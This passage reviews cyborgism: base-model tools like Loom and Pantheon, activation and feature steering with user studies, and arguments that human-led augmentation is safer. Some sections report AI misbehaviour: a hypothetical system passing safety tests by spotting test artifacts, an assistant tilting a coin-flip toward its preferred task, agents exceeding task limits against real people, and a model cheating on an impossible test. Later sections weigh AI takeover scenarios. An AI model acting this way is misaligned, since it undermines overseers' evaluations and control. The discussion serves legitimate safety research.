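Most of the experiments so far gave people and AI questions with right answers, so the AI's advice helped only when it was good. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus (2023) proposed a different use, in which alignment researchers generate a lot of varied text with a base model, keep the few passages that advance their own thinking and throw away the rest. Janus is the pseudonym of a researcher who had spent months experimenting with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

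The proposal builds on a September 2022 essay by janus, which described base models as simulators. A simulator predicts how a situation might develop, picks one of the likely developments at random, adds it to the situation and predicts again. A base model does this with text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the text is a conversation between a surgeon and a spy, each character's lines will fit that character's aims, but those aims are not the model's own. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains that earlier writers on AI safety had debated which of several imagined designs would be safest, and that janus argued language models were none of them.

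Base models have several properties that make them hard to turn into agents. A small change in wording can lead to completely different text. The model can process only a limited stretch of text at once, so it loses track of what came earlier in a long document. Its only information about the present situation is what the text implies, and the quality of its output varies greatly between attempts.

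Kees and janus think these habits become strengths once a person supplies the direction. A model that is easily diverted will follow any line of thought. It can also look at a problem afresh as soon as someone clears the text, which a researcher who has been stuck for a week cannot do. It will reason from an impossible premise or write as almost any character. And uneven quality matters much less to someone who keeps only the best attempt. If a continuation has probability q of containing a useful idea, the chance of getting at least one from N independent attempts is:

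1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 5 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance and fifty give 92 per cent.

The person still has to recognise the useful idea, and people in Shi and colleagues' experiments often failed to recognise a right answer in a list of three. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees, 2023), a practical guide to the method, concedes that this gets harder the less the user knows about the subject.

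### Working in Loom

Janus built a program called Loom for working this way. It saves every continuation in a branching tree, whereas a chat window shows a single conversation. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described an early interface of this kind. *OpenLoom*, a proposed common standard for such programs, credits Reynolds and McDonell with the concept.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how an unsafe AI system could pass a long series of safety tests. A base model may not answer a direct question, so she first writes a context, meaning a document in which a good answer would naturally come next. She invents an official inquiry and stops in the middle of a sentence: "Asked how the system had passed all 400 tests, the chief inspector replied that". Then she generates four continuations:

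- the tests had followed the approved procedure.
- every test used the same tidy file names, which real work never did.
- she had been in hospital that month.
- each test ended after an hour, and the faults began on the second day.

She chooses the second, because it suggests that a system might recognise a test from superficial details. She edits it to add that the system had read reports of earlier inspections, and generates four more continuations from there. Two repeat the point, so she prunes them. In another, the inspectors start hiding their tests among ordinary jobs. She follows that branch for three paragraphs, until the inquiry turns into a courtroom romance. She then returns to the node (saved passage) where she made her first choice, picks the sentence about the second day and starts a new branch. After half an hour she has two hypotheses to investigate, but no evidence for either,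 because the inquiry is fictional.

At each node, the model receives only the text on the path leading to it. Once she has chosen the sentence about file names, later continuations build on it, so she can influence the text without typing a word. This is a form of steering, which means influencing where a line of thought or a model's output goes. However, someone who only picks from the model's continuations may have less control than it seems.

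She can also change how varied the continuations are. A setting called temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 94 and 6, and a temperature of 2 makes them 67 and 33. The guide recommends temperatures between 0.5 and just above 1 for base models. Above 1.5, users mostly got gibberish, because thousands of unsuitable tokens each become a little more likely. The guide also describes generating five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and only one or two a few levels down.

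Reynolds and McDonell worked out where branching is worthwhile. Sometimes only one next token makes sense, and the model gives it a probability above 99 per cent. Forcing a second branch there produces nonsense. Their adaptive method selects the most likely tokens one by one until their combined probability passes a threshold, then opens a branch for each. With a threshold of 90 per cent and tokens at 60, 25 and 10 per cent, it opens three branches. If one token has 99 per cent, the text continues without branching.

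Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that users became passive when an interface made text easy to generate but hard to change. Users then relied almost entirely on the model's output, as if playing a text adventure game. In response, the two researchers added easier editing, separate notes and ways to join two branches. The public version of socketteer's *loom* has similar features, and can save an edited passage beside the original.

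### Why not use an assistant?

Kees and janus preferred base models mainly because assistant training narrows what a model writes, which users call mode collapse. Ten continuations may be ten versions of one answer. In that case the calculation above overstates the benefit of trying again, because the attempts are not independent. Raising the temperature helps only a little. Users who connected ChatGPT's GPT-4 to a Loom found that it gave nearly the same text each time at temperatures below about 1.2, and incoherent text not far above 1.3. Assistants also tended not to accept strange premises or drop their usual character.

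Kees and janus also chose base models for safety reasons, since assistant training makes a model more goal-directed and they wanted all the goals in the system to come from the person.

But base models have a serious weakness for research. They continue the text they are given, so a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. The guide therefore separates "variance-friendly" work, such as fiction, from "variance-hostile" work, such as scientific papers. If a story takes an odd turn, the model can continue as if the author intended it, but if a paper contains one false claim, the most plausible continuation may be the rest of a bad paper.

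The guide places technical alignment research, which cyborgism was meant to speed up, on the side hostile to base models. It suggests using base models for the more open-ended parts, such as finding questions and possible methods, and then developing the best ideas with an assistant. The guide describes trying this with a GPT-3 base model and GPT-4, and acknowledges that the comparison was unfair to base models because GPT-4 was also newer and stronger.

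### Ten thousand pages

Janus gives the fullest account of using the method in an appendix to the proposal. Janus began in 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, and found that more attempts usually produced a far better continuation than the first. They built a web app that showed up to a dozen continuations at once, and later built Loom. Their largest tree reached about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300. They generated anywhere from a few continuations to a hundred at a time, and usually added no more than a paragraph before choosing again. They used the results to explore new concepts, draft posts, argue with simulated alignment researchers and produce imaginary comments on their drafts.

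After using GPT-3 extensively, janus wrote that it had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and contributing to the field is hard anyway. But they claimed large indirect benefits. By 2020 they had understood why models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, about two years before this became widely known. The idea of models as simulators also came from their sessions with GPT-3. Janus believed that long, open-ended use had helped them notice strange behaviour that others would miss, and had prepared them to steer stronger models later.

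The admission is credible because it goes against janus's own interest. The account shows that one very dedicated person could work this way, and how, but not how much the method helped, because nobody knows what janus would have learned from spending the same months on ordinary experiments. As janus points out, other heavy users of GPT-3 also discovered the value of step-by-step reasoning, so long use of the model may matter more than Loom.

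Janus reports a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT had already suggested it days or months before. This is weaker evidence of GPT's contribution than it sounds, because in 10,000 pages some passage will resemble almost any idea. A passage would count as a contribution only if janus had picked it out as promising at the time.

Reynolds and McDonell's test adds little evidence. The five users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, and three described a new sense of creative freedom, but nobody compared their stories with what they would have written unaided.

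One commenter on the proposal predicted that cyborgism would hardly speed up research, because the person remains the bottleneck, and would have been very surprised by a gain of even 50 per cent. To speed up research that much, a tool would have to eliminate a third of the time it takes, if the rest took as long as before. That seems a lot for a tool whose users must read every continuation they consider. Kees and janus called much of their evidence anecdotal. They hoped more for kinds of thinking that people could not do before than for faster work of the usual kind, and such gains would be even harder to measure.

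### When the text feels like one's own thoughts

Kees and janus wanted people to steer a model as if it were part of their own mind. Some users who came close to this found it unpleasant. One commenter, Flipnash, described losing any barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a video game player stops noticing the controller and feels that they are the character on the screen. As a result, what the characters said could hurt them. Flipnash also warned about losing sleep, having found it unpleasant to go without it while reading a model's hallucinations.

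Flipnash also warned that a base model continues the mood of a text along with its content, so someone who writes a despairing paragraph is likely to get more despair back. Flipnash advised steering towards solutions and abandoning branches about problems that nobody can solve.

Janus had experienced the same loss of a barrier and had designed interfaces to produce it. They found that seeing several continuations side by side softened the effect, because each was plainly one possibility among many, but passages that felt true still affected them. Janus thought only psychologically healthy and resilient people should work this way. Another commenter warned that simulators could be addictive for people who wanted to escape the real world. Janus replied that most people who came to work on alignment would probably avoid this, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun. A different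 commenter, unlike Flipnash, felt most fully themselves when writing with an AI. These are a few self-reports from enthusiasts, so they identify risks but don't show how common those risks are.

### Pantheon

Loom is demanding to use because the user has to write in ways that suit the model. Kees and Vanhanen (2024), in *Pantheon Interface*, tried to reverse this. In Pantheon, the user types their thoughts one at a time, as in a diary. AI characters called daemons read them and add questions or comments, which the user can ignore. The daemons see only what the user has written, not each other's remarks, and the program picks at random which one responds. Pantheon costs roughly a dollar an hour to run.

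Kees and Vanhanen had planned to build the daemons from base models, and wrote prompts that gave them interesting personalities. But a base model's predictions depend on a document keeping the style it began in, so when a user's notes appeared in the middle of a daemon's prompt, the daemon lost its character and produced nonsense. The published version therefore runs the daemons on a chat model and uses a base model only to predict the user's next thought.

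The chat model brought back mode collapse. To stop the daemons from repeating themselves, Kees and Vanhanen had each daemon draft a long list of comments and then select from it, partly for surprise. One user found many better questions among the discarded drafts. They were obvious follow-ups, which people often need when developing an idea. Kees and Vanhanen had noticed the same problem. They published no test of whether Pantheon improved anyone's thinking, and said they expected to move on to other projects. Vanhanen has since co-founded a company, Mosaic Labs, and still works on new interfaces for language models.

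### The practice in 2026

Base models are still available, but pure ones are harder to find. Developers typically mix examples of instructions and answers into the later phases of pretraining, so a model labelled "base" may already behave somewhat like an assistant, as VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* explains. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* release includes an exception called TrueBase, which the company saved after 10 trillion tokens of training, before adding any instruction data. The full model has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and Arcee began releasing it on 27 January (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

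The European Open Source AI Index lists smaller base models, including Olmo 3 from the research institute Ai2 and Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the chipmaker AMD published versions of its Instella-MoE model from every stage of training. None of these models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This fits the 2023 guide's forecast that the public would get fewer of the best base models but a continuing supply of open ones.

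Few people seem to work with base models in this way. The most convenient version of Loom is probably celeste's *Loom* (2023), an add-on for the note-taking program Obsidian. By February 2026 it had been downloaded about 6,300 times, including nine times in the latest week. The *Cyborgism* page on LessWrong, the forum where the proposal appeared, is only a stub, and most of the recent posts under it are about related subjects. These figures miss some users, because the community also had a private chat server and versions of Loom that it never released. Janus worked intensively with GPT-3 for only about six months, though in 2023 they intended to start again.

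Branching has spread beyond base models. *textile*, a later loom, also works with assistants such as Claude and GPT-4. Users can still compare and revisit an assistant's continuations, but these vary less, and variety was the original reason for having so many branches.

The method has produced several tools, much practical knowledge about prompting and one influential idea, but it is hard to name a result in alignment research that depended on it. Janus expected the next generation of models to be much more directly useful, but there seems to be no controlled test of whether researchers think better with a base model and a Loom than with an ordinary assistant.

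### Are current models still simulators?

The simulator view is influential, and Anthropic researchers have examined how well it fits current assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which credits janus among several earlier writers, suggests that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot is dealing with a character, much as a reader of a novel is.

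Claude Opus 4.6 normally writes a poem about cats when asked for one. When researchers gave it the same request without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. This suggests that its training as an assistant had not replaced its ability to continue other kinds of text.

Another test found a difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the base model Anthropic made it from. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the AI will work out a probability with dice, and if it lands tails, the AI will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured whichever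 result led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

The coin belongs to the user's part of the text, so a pure simulator playing the Assistant should have no reason to favour heads. The simulator view therefore fits the base model well and the assistant only partly. The result also supports using base models for cyborgism. A researcher who uses an assistant to imagine how events might unfold may get a future tilted towards the assistant's preferences, with no sign of the tilt in the text.

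Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from its character. At one extreme, the model could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it could have alien goals and play the Assistant only when that serves them. They did not find that their account became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded training after pretraining. But they expect that more of this training could give models goals and abilities that did not come from any simulated character.

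## Can people steer a model through its internal features?

Someone working in Loom influences a text by choosing and editing words. A user can also influence the text by changing the numbers inside the model while it writes. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, gave users this kind of control for designing fonts. A user could start from any font and gradually make it bolder, narrower or more slanted.

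A letter drawn on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. Carter and Nielsen used a neural network that had learned, from more than 50,000 fonts, to draw a letter from only 40. To find out how those 40 numbers change as a font gets bolder, the tool compares a few bold fonts with a few that are not bold:

bolding vector = average of the bold fonts − average of the non-bold fonts

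new font = old font + amount × bolding vector

Suppose the first two of the 40 numbers average 2.0 and 0.5 in the bold fonts, and 0.5 and 1.0 in the others. The first two numbers of the bolding vector are then the differences, 1.5 and −0.5. If a font's first two numbers are 1.0 and 2.0, adding half of the vector changes both to 1.75. (The real tool also rescales the result.) Users can make a new control just by supplying examples, such as five to ten fonts with serifs and five to ten without.

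The network had also learned some of the practices of good designers. When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it moves the bar down to keep the hole above it open, whereas a program that only thickened every line would soon fill the hole in. Carter and Nielsen argued that people would absorb such operations and start to think with them, as they do with the operations in Photoshop or a spreadsheet.

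The results were rough, with ragged edges and missing serifs when the bolding was strong. A learned direction can also change features it wasn't meant to change. In some models of faces, adding a smile made the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. Carter and Nielsen expected much better methods to replace these simple vectors within a few years.

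### From fonts to sentences

Language models turned out to respond to the same arithmetic. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers work from. To find a direction for caution, a researcher can run the model on cautious paragraphs and on confident ones, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract. While the model writes, a program then adds a multiple of that difference at the same layer:

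new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A positive strength should make the text more cautious, and a negative one more confident. Researchers call this activation steering. Our doctor could use it to make the conclusions of her review more cautious without explaining what was wrong with them.

This method finds only directions that someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone specifying them first. It is a second, smaller network trained to describe the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, and then to rebuild the activations from that description. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the number of features in use. The main comparison in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which about ten are active at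 a time. Each feature has its own direction but no name, so another language model usually reads the passages that activate it most and writes a label.

To steer with a feature, a program can fix it at a chosen value. If the feature is now at z, the chosen value is c and its direction is d, this works out as:

new activations = old activations + (c − z) × d

To raise a feature from 2 to 10, people add 8 units of its direction to the model's activations and leave the rest unchanged.

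The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's Claude that the public could briefly talk to in May 2024. Anthropic had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and set it artificially high, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*. A podcast episode, *Finding Millions of Readable Concepts Inside a Real, Deployed AI Model* (2026), puts the setting at about ten times the feature's natural maximum. The model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge, which gave the post *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* its title. This was evidence that a feature can cause what its label describes. But Anthropic had chosen the feature and the setting, and the people chatting with the model could not change either.

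### Does it work better than asking?

Anyone who wants a model to mention a bridge can simply ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using two small open models from Google. Each method had to work a concept into the answer to an unrelated request. An AI judge gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency, and the overall score was:

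3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any of the three marks is zero, the whole score is zero, as with a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the question.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Best fine-tuning method (further training on examples) | 0.74 |
| LoRA, a common light form of fine-tuning | 0.62 |
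| Best steering method, a direction trained for the purpose | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages, as in the font tool | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.17 |

Prompting beat steering by more on the larger of the two models, probably because that model followed instructions better. If this trend continues, prompting's lead will be even larger on current models.

Side effects explain part of the gap. With every method, increasing the strength made the model worse at following the request. At the earlier layers, too much strength eventually made even the concept itself less present. Some features work only within a very narrow range of strengths. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering with one existing type of autoencoder requires precise tuning, without which the model repeats the same tokens.

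Bad labels explain another part. Wu and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, and found that the labels often described particular words and missed broader ideas. A label can also be right about what activates a feature but wrong about what turning it up does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also makes this distinction.

Jørgensen and Hansen measured how much steering improves when features have better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and matched features to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept only the 50 best matches and chose a strength for each feature separately. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the earlier score for autoencoders. Prompting still worked better, and it also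 improved with the clearer labels. The result fits the argument of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the features have to be the right ones. It also means that most of the catalogued features may be useless for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

A more basic problem is that moving a slider further may not produce more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of directions that each work alone but produce a third, unrelated behaviour when added together. These cases show that testing a control at one setting doesn't guarantee what it will do at another, or when combined with another control. Hewitt built them on purpose,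 so they don't show how often a user would meet one.

### Steering with single neurons

A neuron is one of the model's small computing units. It calculates a number, multiplies a fixed direction by it and adds the result to the activations. Every neuron therefore already provides a direction for steering, but for years most researchers thought neurons too confusing to use. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which is the standard reason for training autoencoders (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

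Several groups have revised this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, much of which came from one old image model with design problems. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

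Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", whether that refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron has a simple effect even though its causes seem unrelated, and a label for someone steering the model with a slider needs to describe that effect. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

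In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models using neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple search. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. Neuron-based controls could be easier to build, because nobody has to train an autoencoder or collect examples first. They might also be easier to label correctly. But if AxBench is a guide, matching other steering methods still leaves them behind prompting.

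Researchers still disagree about how simple the neurons in larger models are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Adjusting a single neuron may therefore have less effect in a large model, because so many others contribute to each token.

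### What people do with the controls

Neuronpedia lets visitors look up a feature by its label and turn it up or down in a chat. The company Goodfire has built similar controls. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes training an autoencoder on chat conversations, labelling its features automatically and adjusting them to change the model's answers. In November 2026, Goodfire published an atlas of neurons alongside Tigges, Kowal and colleagues' *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

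Steering a model through its features requires access to its activations, which the companies behind the strongest models don't normally give to users. For now, people who want to steer a model this way usually have to use a weaker one. Anthropic is also concentrating its interpretability research on safety problems, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

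Two small studies have tested whether people do better with such controls than with prompts. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had 14 people plan holidays, meals and gifts with a chatbot that came in four versions. One had a slider, for example from "budget" to "luxury". In another, people chose between sample answers beforehand. The third adjusted itself to their comments, and the fourth took only prompts.

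The researchers compared each person's stated preference with the preference expressed in the chatbot's answers. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.11 with prompts alone, 0.46 with the slider and 0.59 after the sample answers. But people did not feel significantly more satisfied or more in control with any steered version than with prompting. The measure also favoured steering, because the researchers scored only the preference that the slider controlled, and a person typing prompts might have cared more about something else.

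When steering went wrong, people corrected the chatbot by telling it what they wanted. The sample answers led the chatbot to treat one participant as a bargain hunter, so they had to keep asking for more luxurious gifts. This worked because Bo and colleagues had deliberately chosen a model that still responded to prompts while being steered. In their earlier tests, stating a preference about cost did not significantly change the other four models' responses. With one of those models, a badly set slider could override what the user says.

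*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) came closer to testing whether steering helps people think. Its program generates 30 versions of a text, finds up to three directions in which the activations vary most, and has a language model name each direction. For a description of a thunderstorm, it offered sliders called Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance. Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five with prompts, using the same model.

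| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Average time per draft | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Success in their own opinion (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would choose it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders saved effort, even though the program took about 15 seconds to respond to each new setting. Only the writers judged the results, so whether the sliders improved the writing is unknown. People gave a middling answer when asked if each slider changed only what its label described. Most checked the changes in a view that marked the differences between drafts.

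All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One had wanted the storm in their draft to feel more uncomfortable and, on seeing the Dissonance slider, said "I couldn't think of how to describe it". That person learned a way to think about the draft, which is a different benefit from getting the model to change it.

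This benefit may not have come from looking inside the model. In a follow-up, eight other people compared the names of DimSteer's controls with names that GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary OpenAI chat model, had suggested for the same tasks, without using the sliders themselves. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They rated 29 per cent of its controls as both useful and unexpected, against 17 per cent of the chat model's, but found slightly more of the chat model's controls useful overall. A writer might therefore get much of the same help by asking a chatbot for ten ways to change a draft.

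Carter and Nielsen had made a stronger claim, that people would come to think in terms of the controls. Testing this would require taking the sliders away after people had used them. Half of Mallavarapu and Gu's participants used the sliders first and prompts afterwards, and all participants wrote down what they wanted to change before each draft. If the idea of dissonance had stuck, those who had already used the sliders should have asked for it more often than those who had not. A better test would use a new piece of writing for which no slider had suggested dissonance.

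## Is it safer to keep people as the agents?

Licklider's reason for having people set the goals has weakened as machines have improved, and many people who favour augmentation now appeal to safety instead. Their case is spread over several essays and papers, but it comes down to five premises:

1. The gravest risk from AI comes from systems that pursue goals different from ours. The harm in question is loss of control, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back.
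2. In augmentation, the AI has no lasting goals and does not direct the work. This removes the motive for a takeover.
3. We understand human goals better than the goals an AI might acquire. This makes it less likely that whoever is in charge wants something nobody foresaw.
4. People work slowly compared with machines. This limits how far any harm can spread before someone reacts, whether it starts with an accident or with bad intentions.
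5. People see the intermediate steps. This helps them catch ordinary mistakes, and also deception by the AI.

If all five hold, an AI system that strengthens a person's thinking is safer than an equally capable autonomous agent. Kees and janus rely on several of these premises in *Cyborgism*, though their aim was narrower. They expected that unless people coordinated to avoid it, someone would eventually build an agent powerful enough to take control, and they wanted to get as much useful research as possible done before that happened.

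### Do the worst harms need an AI with its own goals?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the danger from advanced AI comes from agency. Leading companies are trying to build agents that can plan and act across almost any task a person can do. Experiments have shown that agents may deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as keeping themselves running. The paper proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would assist human researchers and act as a guardrail against agents that others build anyway. The argument is precautionary and doesn't depend on proof that agents will cause a catastrophe.

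Agents have already gone beyond their instructions. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside the limits of their task. It was one of several such incidents across the industry, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These incidents support the premise only in part, because an agent can exceed its task without having a lasting goal that conflicts with ours. But they show that a system that chooses its own steps may choose some that its operators would not have approved.

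Some researchers doubt that the worst outcomes require a conflict of goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence through a series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, it weakens voting, consumer choice and the other ways people control the economy, culture and the state. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, that this could happen even if every AI system faithfully served some person or group. Civilisation might still drift towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

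This objection weakens the premise more than the conclusion. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose influence because AI replaces them, and augmentation keeps them at work. A hospital has a reason to listen to a doctor if it needs her to understand its reviews. If it needs only her signature, that reason mostly disappears, even though she is still officially in charge.

### Is the AI in augmentation free of goals?

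Kees and janus could say that their AI had no lasting goals because they used base models. Most people now work with assistants, which can show preferences of their own, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the coin-flip test. Models can also persist in a task despite obstacles. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model given a test that a setup error had made impossible. It tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

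Kees and janus's own account of agency gives part of the answer. They argue that agents are powerful because their preferences push many steps of a line of thought in the same direction, and that a preference affecting only one step has little power. A doctor who asks an assistant for a table, checks it and then decides what to do next keeps interrupting that process, whereas an agent running overnight may make hundreds of choices in a row. It is therefore too strong to say that an AI assistant has no goals, but the doctor's choices do break up the AI's, provided she isn't simply following its suggestions.

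A harder problem is that usefulness and agency tend to rise together. Kees and janus give the example of designing a missile. The designer can make it more accurate by reducing turbulence around it or allowing finer adjustments to the launch angle, but nobody can fully predict the wind or the missile's vibrations, which limits its accuracy. To pass that limit, the designer has to install a computer that corrects the course in flight. The missile is now much more useful, but it also does a little of the goal-directed work that the person firing it used to do. Further improvements of this kind gradually turn a tool into an agent.

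Kees and janus apply the same reasoning to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A good oracle has to aim at correct answers, reason coherently over many steps, know the current state of the world and avoid mistakes, and an agent needs the same abilities. They therefore think that a powerful oracle looks much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside, and that research on oracles brings dangerous agents closer even if the oracles are safe. This is a serious difficulty for Scientist AI, whose proponents believe they can make a system trustworthy and non-agentic by design.

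The missile is a particularly clear case because the wind changes faster than anyone on the ground can respond, so only a machine on board can correct for it. A doctor reviewing trials can stop after each step and change direction herself, so delegating saves her time, but she could get the same accuracy another way. Some tools also become more useful without becoming agents. Kees and janus give the example of Wikipedia, which improves as its articles become more accurate and complete. The link between usefulness and agency therefore seems strongest where events move quickly, or where the main benefit of delegating is to save the user's time.

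That second condition covers a lot of paid work. It also creates a temptation, which Kees and janus noticed in their own plan, to replace the augmentation tool with an autonomous model. Each time a researcher prunes a branch or picks a continuation, she produces a record of good steering, and developers could use such records to train a model that steers itself.

Kees and janus acknowledge in a footnote that the human and the AI together function as an agent. This agent plans, remembers what it has done and pursues a goal more ably than the human could alone. Kees and janus rely on the agent's goals coming from the human, but one commenter objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of.

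Another commenter expected the failure to look more like a new goal that neither part had before than a struggle for control. Suppose the doctor likes finishing reviews, and her assistant writes most fluently about drugs with large, tidy trials. Even if neither of them ever preferred those drugs, over a few years she might review more and more of them and neglect the others.

The same commenter still thought that such a combination would be easier to align in many ways than an AI alone. The problem develops more gradually, and people have long experience of technologies that change how they think. A hospital can also ask the doctor why she chose those drugs and hold her responsible for the answer. But this works only if someone notices the drift. Kees and janus list a formal account of agency among the things still missing, and warn that without one, researchers might unknowingly build a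 system in which the human is not the source of the agency.

### Known goals, slow work and visible steps

We may know what people want and still not find it reassuring. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He reasons that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward models for being kind and honest and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. He sees newer training methods as a threat to this advantage because they increasingly reward models for completing automated tasks rather than for good character.

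He also grants that we know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value. Most people like friendship, games and pleasure, but an AI might care about something strange. This wider uncertainty matters a great deal for the risk of a power seizure, because only those with unusually bad values are likely to attempt one.

A small calculation shows how. Score values on a scale where the average person is at 0 and the standard deviation among people is 1. Suppose that an AI scores 1 on average, so we expect it to be better than a person, but that the standard deviation of our uncertainty about it is 2. Suppose also that anyone, human or AI, seizes power if they get the chance and score below −2. If both sets of scores follow bell curves:

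| | Average score | Chance of scoring below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AI | 1 | 6.7% | −2.9 |

The AI is better than the human on average, but it is about three times as likely to seize power and does slightly worse things with it. The case for trusting human goals therefore holds under these assumptions.

Davidson doesn't accept the cut-off. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient but still give it fairly decent aims. The people most likely to seize power, by contrast, tend to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and may be vengeful or sadistic. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. On the forum LessWrong, which also published *Human Takeover Might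 Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

Nobody can test either view directly. The premise is better supported for everyday work, because there it only requires that we can predict people reasonably well. A hospital, for example, knows roughly what a doctor wants from her job and what would make her stop.

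The argument from pace is easier to make exact. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how much faster a job gets when a machine speeds up only part of it. If the machine takes over a share p of the work and finishes it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the job gets faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − p)

The law limits how much augmentation can speed up research, and one commenter on *Cyborgism* pointed out that it also limits damage. A combination of person and machine can't improve itself explosively if the person has to do part of every round of improvement.

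But the limit loosens as the tool gets better. If a person hands half of the work to the tool, the job goes at most twice as fast. At 90 per cent the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times, as when someone spends 36 seconds approving what used to be an hour's work. By then most of the protection has gone, although a person still takes part in every decision.

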